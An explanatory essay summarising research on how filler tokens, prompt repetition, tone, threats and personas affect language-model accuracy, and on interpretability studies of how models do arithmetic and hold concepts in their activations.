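GPT-4o did not benefit from repetition or filler on either the arithmetic or the competition problems. On the arithmetic, GPT-5.2 benefited clearly from repetition but not from filler. Filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53.2% to 31.8% on the arithmetic but raised it from 46.1% to 53.3% on the competition problems.

Greenblatt's results are most reliable for the Anthropic models, because only those models allowed a prefill. For the others, Greenblatt put "Answer:" at the end of the user's message. Lei and colleagues found that opening words placed there do little to stop a model from writing out its working, although Greenblatt's solved examples and strict instruction should have helped prevent this.

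Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, found a similar spread in 13 models. They used ten solved examples and a count to 100. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 45.8% to 57.0% on nested arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplying two four-digit numbers. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7.3 points on multiplication but nothing on nested arithmetic, and GLM-5, an open Chinese model, showed no significant gain on either. Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, rising from 61.7% to 91.7% on nested arithmetic, but it did not allow a prefill, and Baherwani and colleagues warn that selection effects may have influenced its result.

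The kind of filler matters too, but its effect can't be predicted from its meaning. In Greenblatt's runs of Opus 4.5 on the competition problems, a count, rows of dots and 300 words of lorem ipsum (dummy Latin text) all brought accuracy to 50% or 51%. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds of filler on Qwen3-235B, including animal names, colors and the digits of pi. On multiplication, the kinds that did the most harm when the prompt had no solved examples gave the best results when it did. Accuracy for a larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, fell from about 90% to almost zero when the filler consisted of words such as fruits or colors. The model had started writing at length instead of giving short answers. A similar change might explain Gemini 3 Pro's drop in accuracy on arithmetic, but accuracy figures alone can't show whether it does.

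### Why would meaningless text help?

The earlier models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when they answered immediately. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested whether the architecture itself ruled out a benefit. They trained a small model, with four layers and 34 million parameters, on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model must decide whether any three items in a list have digits that add up to a multiple of 10 in every column. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the answer is yes, because the last three items give 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 in the left column and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10 in the right.

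The number of possible triples grows with the cube of the list's length, but an attention layer relates positions only in pairs. When dots follow the list, each dot's position can hold the sum of one pair, and the next layer can check whether a third item completes the triple. The model reached 100% accuracy with dots but failed without them, even after five times as many training steps.

In training, the model learned to use the dots only when Pfau and colleagues mixed the dotted examples with written solutions that broke the puzzle into the same independent pair sums. Solutions in which each step depended on the one before did not teach it to use them. They concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, but that nothing in the architecture prevented it. Greenblatt found that some later models benefit without any known training of this kind. The earliest was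 Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, which improved slightly when he repeated the problem.

Filler can't do everything that written steps do, even in a model that uses it well. A hundred dots give the network a hundred more positions for parallel computation, but unlike written steps, they don't get around the fixed number of layers. Parts of nested arithmetic can still be computed in parallel because they don't depend on each other. In (77 − −56) − (−65 − …), for example, the network can compute the first bracket, 133, without using the second.

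One explanation for the gains is extra room for parallel computation. Another is that the network processes the problem a second time. The network can attend only to earlier text, so when it processes the first number in an expression, it has no information about what follows. If the expression appears twice, the network can use the whole first copy when it processes each number in the second.

The best evidence that rereading helps comes from Leviathan, Kalman and Matias's *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025). They asked seven models not to reason, and compared giving the prompt once with giving it twice. Repetition was significantly better in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and never significantly worse. The gain was larger when multiple-choice options came before the question, as one would expect if repetition helps by letting the model process the options after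 it has read the question. On a task that required finding the 25th name in a list of 50, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21.33% to 97.33%. Padding the prompt with periods to the same length did not help.

Adding periods did not help the models, which seems to contradict the experiments with filler. Leviathan and colleagues told the models to ignore the periods as irrelevant, but Greenblatt's test suggests that such a label makes little difference. The results may differ because Leviathan's models were mostly older or because the tasks depended more on reading than on calculation. The tasks could also explain why GPT-4o gained from repetition in this study but not in Greenblatt's.

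When Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, repeating the prompt usually made no significant difference, with 5 significant gains, 1 loss and 22 ties. They point out that a model's reasoning often starts by restating the question, which already provides a second copy.

### What happens at the filler tokens

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) examined the internals of two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They used questions with known intermediate results, such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" (74 + 6 = 80). Filler raised Kimi K2's accuracy on these questions from 27.3% to 35.6%, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31.1% to 61.0%. Greenblatt had found almost no benefit for DeepSeek V3 on nested arithmetic, so how much filler helps the same model depends on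 the task.

Brauer and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens to see what the network was computing. They took the activations at each layer and filler position and applied the matrix that normally turns the last layer's output into token scores, which gives a rough idea of which token the activations point towards. In the addition questions, the first number tended to appear at the first few dots and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, the two numbers were still there but the sum was missing, so the model had usually recalled the numbers but failed to add them.

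Brauer and colleagues then tested whether the answer depends on this information. They paired questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied what the model had stored at the filler positions for one question into its run on the other. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to about 11th in the model's ranking, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The filler positions therefore help to produce the answer, although they rarely determine it alone.

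The same study suggests that rereading and extra computation overlap. Without filler, up to 15.8% of the attention from the position where the model writes its answer goes to the question. With filler, this share falls to 3–4% at the same layer, and much of the attention goes to the filler. The filler positions in turn read from the question and from each other. Filler placed before the question gave no benefit, as both explanations predict, because the model has nothing to reread or compute yet. This result also counts against the idea that filler simply makes the model more careful.

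Neither explanation covers every case. Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions in Qwen3-235B from attending to anything before them, so those positions could not have computed anything about the question. The model still gained from the filler on multiplication without solved examples. The researchers suggest that filler may also help by redistributing attention or by changing where the answer appears. Greenblatt had described the effect as a basic form of "meta-cognition", meaning that the model decides fairly flexibly what to work on. When a reader questioned this, he agreed that the cause could be something less interesting.

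### Irrelevant and misleading instructions

Keeping the task but replacing its instruction with an irrelevant or wrong one tests wording more directly than using filler, which has no meaning. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, did this with a reading task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The models answered only "yes" or "no", so no written steps could affect the result.

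Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 templates. Some gave a sensible instruction, such as to judge whether the second sentence could be inferred from the first. Others gave an instruction for a different task, either related (judging whether one sentence paraphrased the other) or unrelated (judging whether the text was sports news). Some contained an irrelevant remark about boiling bonito flakes for stock, and some consisted of only the two sentences. The models ranged from 235 million parameters to 175 billion (GPT-3). Webson and Pavlick trained most of them on 4 to 256 examples in each template, but gave GPT-3 its examples in the prompt.

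The models learned as fast with the irrelevant remark as with a sensible instruction. Misleading templates made no practical difference to GPT-3, but their effect on T0, a model trained to follow instructions, depended on the template. T0 did as well with the paraphrase question as with a sensible one, but worse with the unrelated tasks. On the whole, the models did far worse with templates that had no added words, so having some text there helped even when it had nothing to do with the task.

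The examples may explain much of this, since a model that has seen 32 correct answers hardly needs an instruction. But even with no examples, the smaller version of T0 did about as well with misleading templates as with sensible ones. Only T0++, which had trained on more datasets than the other versions, scored differently on every category of template. Even T0++ did better on the misleading templates than a person who followed them literally would have. Webson and Pavlick take this as evidence that the models were not using instructions as people do.

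The study's models are now very old, and its evidence on instruction training was mixed. T0++ was more sensitive to meaning without examples, but with examples, T0 distinguished sensible templates from misleading ones less well than a model of the same size without that training. The result is best read as a warning that a model's success after an instruction is not evidence that it used the instruction, unless the model also does worse with a wrong instruction.

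### Threats, tips, manners and personas

People often advise offering the model money, warning it of consequences or calling it an expert. An informal test published online tried ten such additions on 40 models, each of which did ten multiplications under every wording. The differences from a plain request were small. An offer of $500 lowered accuracy by 1.25 percentage points, bullying by 1 point and a "last chance" warning by 2 points. A panicked plea for help lowered it by 3.5 points, with 21 answers getting worse, 7 getting better and 372 staying the same. A single comparison would be unlikely to produce that result by chance (p = 0.012), but it is weak evidence because the test tried ten wordings. "Think step by step" was the only addition that raised accuracy, by 3.5 points.

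Adding emotional language to the prompt had equally little effect on factual questions. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior* (2026), encouragement changed accuracy by at most 2.2%, and insecurity barely changed it.

Studies of politeness disagree about whether rude prompts raise or lower accuracy. In *Mind Your Tone* (2025), ChatGPT 4o answered multiple-choice questions more accurately when the prompts were rude. In *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025), which tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, very rude prompts did worse than neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons, usually by a small margin, and Gemini's accuracy was fairly stable. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), ChatGPT 4o answered 570 questions ten times in each tone. It averaged 88.70% with polite prompts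 and 89.04% with rude ones, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs with the same tone.

But an average effect near zero can hide large effects on individual questions. *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), the first of the Prompting Science Reports from the Wharton business school's Generative AI Labs, found that small changes to a prompt can give very different results from the same model. The researchers tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on difficult science questions from a set called GPQA Diamond, with 19,800 runs per prompt for each model, according to The Magazine Manager's *Dispense With The Pleasantries?*. Politeness helped on some questions and hurt on others. Replacing "Please" with "I order" moved accuracy on individual questions by up to 60 points in either direction, but the changes balanced out over the whole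 set, according to Elite Content Marketer's *Prompt Engineering Statistics*, a second-hand source.

So wording can greatly affect a particular answer without making the model better or worse overall. Filler can do this too. In Brauer and colleagues' addition questions, filler turned about 9% of DeepSeek V3's answers from wrong to right, but accuracy rose by about 3 points, so it must have turned many others from right to wrong.

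Personas have a more consistent effect, but only in lowering accuracy. Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Playing Pretend*, the fourth Wharton report, found that telling a model it is a world-class expert does not reliably improve its accuracy. Telling it that it is an expert in the wrong field sometimes lowered accuracy, and telling it that it is a layperson, a young child or a toddler often did. The six models answered graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law (Knowledge at Wharton, *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*). This pattern makes sense because a model can act like a toddler by giving a worse answer than it otherwise would, but telling it that it is a physicist doesn't supply any physics it lacks. Usama and Chang found that persona prompts restructured about half the layers of the smaller models they studied, so a large change in activations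 need not improve the answer.

### When the wording changes the text

Wording affects average accuracy most clearly when it changes what the model writes before its answer. In the test of 40 models, the small overall gain from "Think step by step" came from problems with numbers of four to seven digits, where written steps are useful and still manageable. The instruction raised accuracy on these problems by 17 to 20 points. It lowered accuracy on single-digit products, which a model can recall. With eight digits or more, almost every answer was wrong whatever the prompt.

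Asking for written steps doesn't always produce them, though. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) compared GPT-4's scores with people's. After "Let's think step-by-step", GPT-4 sometimes gave its reasons before the score, sometimes gave none, and sometimes gave them only after the score, when they could no longer influence it. A firmer instruction made it give its reasons first, but its scores then agreed with people's less well than they had without any reasoning, so written steps don't help on every task.

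Even a change of tone can alter how much a model writes. In the 2026 study of tone, GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI reasoning model, used an average of about 1,366 tokens per question with polite prompts and 1,199 with rude ones, or 12% fewer. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) reports the opposite effect in GPT-4, which produced more than 14 extra tokens when prompts were not polite. If the extra text includes useful steps, a polite word could change accuracy through those steps alone.

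One early experiment appears to show that wording matters much less when there are no steps. Battle and Gollapudi (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, combined phrases such as "You are an expert mathematician" and "This will be fun!" into 60 system prompts. They tried each on up to 100 word problems from GSM8K, with and without a request for written reasoning. On 100 problems, accuracy varied with the wording as follows:

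| Model | Without written steps | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 8–11% | 35–44% |
| Llama2-13B | 7–8% | 41–49% |
| Llama2-70B | 16–18% | 62–70% |

The ranges are much wider with written steps, and Battle and Gollapudi describe the smaller models as nearly indifferent to wording without them. But a model that solves only 8% of the problems has little room to vary. Relative to average accuracy, the spread between prompts was no smaller without steps than with them. For Mistral-7B, the standard deviation was about 7% of the mean without steps and 5% with them. The experiment is consistent with the idea that wording acts mainly through the text it produces, but it can't establish it. (The best prompt that any of the models devised for itself cast the task as a *Star Trek* mission, which few people would have guessed.)

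Brauer and colleagues provide a cleaner case of an instruction leading a model to write text that helps it, even though the text is meaningless. They gave Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, solved examples containing filler and told it not to reason in words. In 71% of attempts, it wrote the filler itself before answering. In those attempts, its accuracy on systems of equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% when it wrote 25 dots, and to 45.8% when it wrote a count to 25. The model may have been more likely to write the filler on problems it could solve, which would inflate the gain. But accuracy also rose, from 31% to 46%, when the researchers inserted the filler themselves, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

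## How does a network do arithmetic, and can a prompt switch it off?

To check whether a model told to guess 36 + 59 added the numbers anyway, researchers need to know what addition looks like in the model's activations. They have a fairly detailed account of this for sums this small.

In many models, 95 is a single token, so the network has to produce it in one forward pass, at the last token of the prompt. Attention heads bring the numbers to that position, and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) process the information at each position with thousands of units called neurons.

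### Two paths to 95

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced this sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. Single neurons are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated things, so the team trained a replacement for the model's MLPs. The replacement has 30 million units, called features, many of which respond to one recognisable thing. The team then traced how the features influenced each other on a given prompt. To see what an addition feature responded to, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated the feature.

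For 36 + 59, the network follows two paths at once. One estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. The other path determines the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 works like an entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums, and it activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Neither path carries a 1 from the units to the tens, although the model described doing so when asked.

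The replacement model only approximates the real model, and it takes the attention patterns as given. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes. They check the traced paths with causal interventions in the real model.

### Many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied individual neurons in four open models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. They used prompts such as "226 − 68 =" for all four basic operations and kept only the prompts that the model answered correctly.

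To find which components matter, the researchers copied each component's activations from a run on one problem into a run on another and measured the effect on the answer. A few attention heads copied the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the middle and later layers produced the answer. The researchers then replaced all activations outside this circuit of heads and MLPs with averages. The circuit alone scored 0.96 on a measure of support for the right answer, where the intact model scores 1 and a model with every component averaged out scores 0.

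About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for the MLPs' part of the arithmetic. Each followed a narrow rule. One neuron in Llama3-8B was active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, this rule leaves 31 candidates. If another neuron raised the scores of numbers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 would remain, and a few more rules could single out 158, so no neuron has to hold the full answer. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to a recognisable type of rule.

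Nikankin and colleagues tested these rules by switching neurons off. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems that rule covered fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, and it fell less on other problems. The loss was only partial because several other rules still supported the right answer. They then switched off neurons from all the rules that applied to a particular problem, which lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons with rules that didn't apply. In Pythia, switching off 25 of the relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

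Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a list of memorised answers. The models' mistakes support this. Slightly more heuristics applied to the problems Llama3-8B got wrong than to those it got right, but in total they gave the right answer less support.

### Numbers as positions on dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B all the sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them right. The activations for a number a turned out to fit a simple formula, in which a fixed matrix multiplies this list:

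a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The list has nine entries: a itself, plus a cosine and a sine for each T. Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle, like a hand on a dial that makes a full turn every T numbers. On the dial for T = 10, the hand points to 6 for 36, 46 and 56. The first entry gives the number's size, which increases along a straight line. Combining a circle with a straight line makes a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark say that the models represent numbers on a helix.

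Adding a number on a dial means turning the hand. On the ten-mark dial, turning the hand nine marks from 6 brings it to 5. The two-mark dial shows that the sum is odd, the five-mark dial shows that it is a multiple of 5, and the hundred-mark dial points to 95. The formula cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y and a similar one for the sine give the new position from the two old ones, so the network doesn't need anything like a moving hand.

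A simplified calculation shows how the dials could combine into one answer. Let s be the true sum, and suppose each dial adds cos(2π(c − s)/T) to the score of a candidate c. When s is 95, the candidate 95 gets 1 from each dial, or 4 in total. The candidate 94 gets only about 1.1, mainly because it is even and 95 is odd. But 85 gets about 3.8, since the three smaller dials give it the same score as 95. The network needs some measure of size to rule out 85, as in the two-path account.

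In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two numbers to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helical representation of the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into token scores. Of the 448 attention heads, 20 account for 84% of the heads' combined effect.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a problem with a different first number and replaced that number's activations with those for the original number. They copied either the full activations or only the part described by the helix. For comparison, they used a summary of the same size from principal component analysis (PCA), a general statistical method. The table shows how much each replacement raised the score of the original answer at the layer where it worked best.

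| Task | Full activations | Helix | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix reproduced 86% of the effect of the full activations, and removing it did about as much harm as removing the activations. For multiplication by 1.5, it reproduced only 66% and did worse than the general summary. The helix therefore accounts well for addition and subtraction, but the models seem to store something else about numbers that they use for other tasks.

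### Do the three accounts agree?

In all three accounts, the network computes several partial facts about the answer in parallel and gets the full answer only by combining them. The partial facts are also similar across the accounts. Haiku's last-digit path does the same job as the ten-mark dial, and its rough-size path does the same job as the hundred-mark dial and the straight line. A rule such as "the result is between 150 and 180" also gives a rough size.

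Researchers mainly disagree about whether this amounts to one method. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a single algorithm, which they call the "Clock". Nikankin and colleagues accept that periodic features are involved, but only as part of a more complex mechanism. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the choice of models can't explain the difference. Much of the disagreement may come from describing the same thing in different ways. A neuron that is active for sums ending in 5 follows a narrow rule, but it could equally be described as responding to one position in a cycle of ten.

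The figures of 96% and 86% measure different things, so they can't be used to choose between the two accounts. The first shows that the circuit contains nearly all the parts that matter, and the second shows how much of the useful information about one number the helix captures. Researchers can use either account to decide what to look for when a prompt tells a model not to add.

### Addition in text that doesn't ask for a sum

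Haiku's addition features are also active in text that contains no arithmetic problem. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for 6 + 9 active in a citation of the journal *Polymer*, volume 36, just before the year 1995. Adding the journal's volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication. The network combined features for the journal's founding date with five of the features it uses for ordinary sums.

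They confirmed this by replacing the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, which changed the model's prediction from 1995 to 1998, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. The 6 + 9 feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period began at minute 6 and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45.

Addition therefore doesn't depend on a request to add, which makes sense because a sum sometimes helps a model predict the next token. But the sum was useful in each of these cases. Lindsey and colleagues found the cases by looking at texts in which the feature was active, so they don't show how often a model is given two numbers and doesn't add them.

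### How context changes what happens to the numbers

Replacing "+" with "−" in a prompt changes what a network does with two numbers. Nikankin and colleagues found that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were important for that operation only. The attention heads bring information about the operator to the last position, where it helps determine which neurons become active. This resembles the "circuit selector" that Bigoulaeva and colleagues described for short instructions. The representation of the numbers changes less, since GPT-J uses the same helix, to different degrees, for sums, differences and simple equations.

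Context can also change how the network uses the result of a calculation without stopping the calculation. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which it correctly completed with 27. The features for 4 + 5 pushed the model towards writing "9" by default, but they also activated features that used 9 as an intermediate step. Other features, which detected the type of expression, favoured the second use. An instruction not to calculate could similarly keep the sum out of the reply without preventing the network from computing it.

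An instruction placed after "36 + 59" can't change the activations at those two numbers, because each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. The instruction can still change the activations at the last position, where the models studied here do the adding.

### Which results depend on the written steps?

Longer problems need intermediate results that a model may not have when it starts to write. *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024) studied when these results appear. A typical problem was "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", which the models solved by writing B = 5, then A = 1 + 5, then A = 6. The team trained linear probes to read each letter's value at every position and layer, and counted a value as available once a probe reached 90% accuracy.

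In the first version of the paper, probes could read B before Qwen2.5-7B had written anything, with 99.7% accuracy, but not A, which takes two operations. Kudo and colleagues concluded that models solve one-step parts in advance and the rest while writing. But in the revised version, *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, accuracy for B before the model wrote anything was 50.5% in Qwen2.5-7B and between 29% and 67% across nine models. Only values that the problem stated outright, such as "B = 2", were available from the start. In three-step problems, each result became available in the line where the model wrote it.

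Both versions agree that results needing two or more operations appear only during the chain of thought. It is less clear whether the models work out B in advance, and a high probe score can't settle it. If the activations record the size of two numbers a and b, a linear probe can add them itself by giving each digit c the score 2c(a + b) − c², which is highest when c equals the sum. A successful probe may therefore show only that the same activations record both 2 and 3. A low probe score is also inconclusive, because the network may store the sum in a form that a linear probe can't read.

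The causal interventions give firmer evidence about the written steps. In the first version of their paper, Kudo and colleagues replaced the activations from which probes could read B with those from a problem where B was 2 + 4. Qwen2.5-7B's final answer then always changed if the model wrote its own steps, but always agreed with the original steps if the researchers kept those in place. In the revised version, the 5 in the line "A = 1 + 5" depended strongly on the activations at "B = 5" but not on those at "B = 2 + 3", so the model was evidently using the written result and not adding again.

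In the same version, Qwen2.5-7B scored 99.5% when it wrote only "B = 5, A = 6" and 77.8% when it wrote only "A = 6". It could still solve most of the problems without writing "B = 5" first, as Haiku did with (4 + 5) × 3.

A model can also stop depending on steps that it continues to write. Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026), in *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, trained an 86-million-parameter model on arithmetic worked out in Indonesian, using a left-to-right teaching method. The model first learned to follow the written procedure. Later in training, it also began retrieving intermediate results without working through the steps. How far training has gone may therefore affect when a result appears, so findings from one model may not apply to others.

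### Do models work out sums they don't need?

If a network adds numbers even when the sum is useless, an instruction not to calculate would have to suppress something the network does almost automatically. Kudo and colleagues included problems with an irrelevant equation, such as "C = 4 + 5" when the question was about A. In the first version of their paper, probes read C with 99.1% accuracy before the model wrote anything, and the team concluded that models tend to do unnecessary calculations. In the revised version, accuracy at that stage ranged from 18% to 64% across the nine models. The highest figure came from Qwen2.5-32B, which might mean that larger models do more unnecessary calculation, but the evidence is weak.

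A smaller experiment in the first version shows how much training matters. Kudo and colleagues trained two eight-layer models from scratch, one only on problems with this fixed layout, where the answer is always the sum of the first three numbers, and the other on a random mixture of equations. Both solved nearly all the test problems, but probes for the irrelevant sum reached only 21.5% accuracy in the first model and 98.2% in the second. The first model had learned to ignore the last equation, while any equation might matter in the second model's training problems. Chat models are trained on numbers in every kind of text, so they are more like the second model, although this doesn't show that they add every pair of numbers in a prompt.

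### What would show that an instruction had stopped the sum?

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku, "Answer in one word. What is 36+59?", and found the same input, addition and sum features as when they gave it the problem alone. An instruction about the length of the reply therefore left the mechanism in place, at least for this one sum. But the instruction didn't forbid calculation, and a model would normally answer such a short sum directly anyway.

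A proper test of whether a prompt can switch off arithmetic would compare a chat model's activations, as well as its replies, under "calculate carefully" and "guess, don't calculate". It would also need an unrelated instruction of similar length to control for the effect of adding text. Asking a model to calculate silently, for example to evaluate 3² − 2, tests the separate question of whether an instruction can start a calculation.

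If the instruction stops the calculation, the activations at the last position should still contain 36 and 59 but not their sum. The feature for 6 + 9 would be inactive, and there would be no helix for 95. The replies would be near 95 but would end in 5 no more often than in other digits. Copying in the missing activations from an ordinary run should make the model answer 95 again.

If the instruction changes only the reply, the feature and the helix should look normal even when the model writes "100". Researchers could confirm this by copying the last-position activations from the guessing run into an ordinary run on another sum, such as 21 + 17. If that run then answered 95, the guessing run must have computed 36 + 59. They would have to copy from a layer where the sum is already complete, which in GPT-J means after layer 18. Activations from an earlier layer might contain only 36 and 59,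 which the ordinary run could then add itself. An answer of 100 would be harder to interpret, because the copied activations would also carry the effect of the instruction.

The two paths in Haiku suggest a third possibility. The instruction might weaken the last-digit path and leave the rough-size path intact. The model would then be making a real estimate. This seems more plausible than a complete stop, because the rough size of the sum is still useful for making a good guess, which has to be near 95.

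Researchers could look for signs of this without access to the activations by collecting many guesses for 36 + 59 and for 36 + 58. If the last-digit path had no influence, the last digits of the guesses should be distributed in much the same way for both sums. But if guesses for 36 + 59 ended in 5 unusually often, and guesses for 36 + 58 in 4, the network would still be working out the last digit despite the instruction.

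## Can a model keep a concept active, or suppress it, when told to?

It is easier to test whether an instruction can add something to a model's activations than whether "guess, don't calculate" stops it from doing a sum. The second test would require showing that something is missing. To test for an addition, an experimenter can tell a model to write a sentence while thinking about an unrelated concept, then look for that concept in its activations. If the model writes the same sentence under every instruction, differences in its activations at that sentence can't come from differences in what it wrote. Anthropic researchers have run two sets of experiments like this on Claude models.

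### Copying a sentence while thinking about aquariums

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told nine Claude models to write a given sentence, such as "The coffee shop was bustling with morning customers", and nothing else. The prompt also included an unrelated word and an instruction either to think about it or not to think about it while writing the sentence.

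Lindsey needed a concept vector for each word. For "aquariums", this meant recording the activations just before the model's reply to "Tell me about aquariums" and subtracting the average for 100 other words in the same request:

v = x(aquariums) − (1/100) · Σ x(other word)

The subtraction removes whatever all these requests have in common. Lindsey then compared v with the activations h at each token of the copied sentence, using their cosine similarity:

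cos(h, v) = (h · v) / (|h| |v|)

The similarity is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The baseline was the similarity with the vectors for other unrelated words.

In Claude Opus 4.1, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network, the activations were strongly similar to the model's representation of "aquariums" when the model was told to think about them. The similarity was lower, but still slightly above zero, when it was told not to. Results varied a lot across 16 randomly chosen word-sentence pairs. The similarity often rose sharply at a few tokens, with no obvious pattern to which ones, so the model did not keep the concept active at a steady level.

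When told to think about the word, all nine models represented it above the baseline and more strongly than when told not to. Most still represented it above the baseline when told not to. The gap between the two conditions usually opened in the second half of the network and narrowed towards the last layers. It was typically larger in the older, less capable models, so its cause is not a recent development.

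### Rewards, threats and passing remarks

Lindsey also tried replacing the direct command with a stated consequence, such as "If you think about aquariums while you write the sentence, you will be rewarded", with "punished" in the negative version. In other pairs, the user would be happy or sad, or would donate to charity or to terrorist organizations. In Opus 4.1, these prompts had much the same effect as commands.

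There is a simpler explanation for this. A pleasant sentence might make the words in it more active than an unpleasant one does, and "don't" might weaken the words that follow it. Lindsey therefore tried sentences with the same contrasts that did not concern the model's own thinking:

- "There is [no] such thing as aquariums."
- "I [don't] often think about aquariums", placed before or after the sentence to copy.
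- "If I think about aquariums while you write the sentence, you will be [rewarded / punished]."

The gap between the positive and negative versions was much smaller or absent with these sentences. The last pair is the most informative because it differs from the effective version only in who does the thinking. The full gap appeared only when the sentence was about what the model itself should think, so a pleasant or unpleasant word was not enough to produce it.

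However, these controls compare positive sentences with negative ones, so they don't show whether "think" makes a concept more active than any mention of it would, or whether "don't think" makes it less active.

### A concept that fades before the output

The similarity with the target word fell back to the baseline by the last layer in Opus 4 and 4.1, but was still above it in the Claude 3 models. The last layer determines the token scores, so a remaining trace of "aquariums" could make the model slightly more likely to write the word. Lindsey describes the concept as a "motor impulse" in the older models and as "silent" in the newer ones.

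In the web version of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey suggests that some attention heads probably bring in information from earlier tokens fairly indiscriminately, so a trace of any word in the prompt would reach the copied sentence. To explain why "think" and "don't think" differ, Lindsey proposes a circuit that estimates how much attention a piece of text deserves and tags it accordingly, so that attention heads take more from text with a high rating. Such a circuit would be useful when a user asks a model to talk about a topic, and the model may reuse it when told to think about one.

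Lindsey also suggests a simple explanation for the fading. More capable models may be more confident about the next token, and the representation of that token may overwhelm all others in the last layers. If so, the fading in newer models doesn't require a special mechanism for keeping a concept out of the output.

These guesses are deliberately simple, and Lindsey did not test them. If they are right, a model that "thinks about" aquariums is using its ordinary ability to tell which parts of a prompt matter.

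### Reading activations as words

A concept vector can only reveal a word that the researcher chose in advance. To see whether a model silently works something out, researchers need a method that can also pick up intermediate results. The Jacobian lens from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, can do this. It starts from this average:

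J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the activation vector at layer ℓ and token t, and h(final, t′) is the last layer's vector at the same token or a later one. The derivative of h(final, t′) with respect to h(ℓ, t) is a matrix, called a Jacobian, that shows how much each number in the final vector changes for a small change in each number in the earlier one.

In a single text, this matrix depends partly on what the text is about. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over token positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, which leaves the effect that an activation tends to have in any context. They then used the average to turn activations into words:

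lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) · h))

W is the matrix that gives the token scores, the norm step rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The result is a ranked list of words that this activation makes the model more likely to write, next or later in the text.

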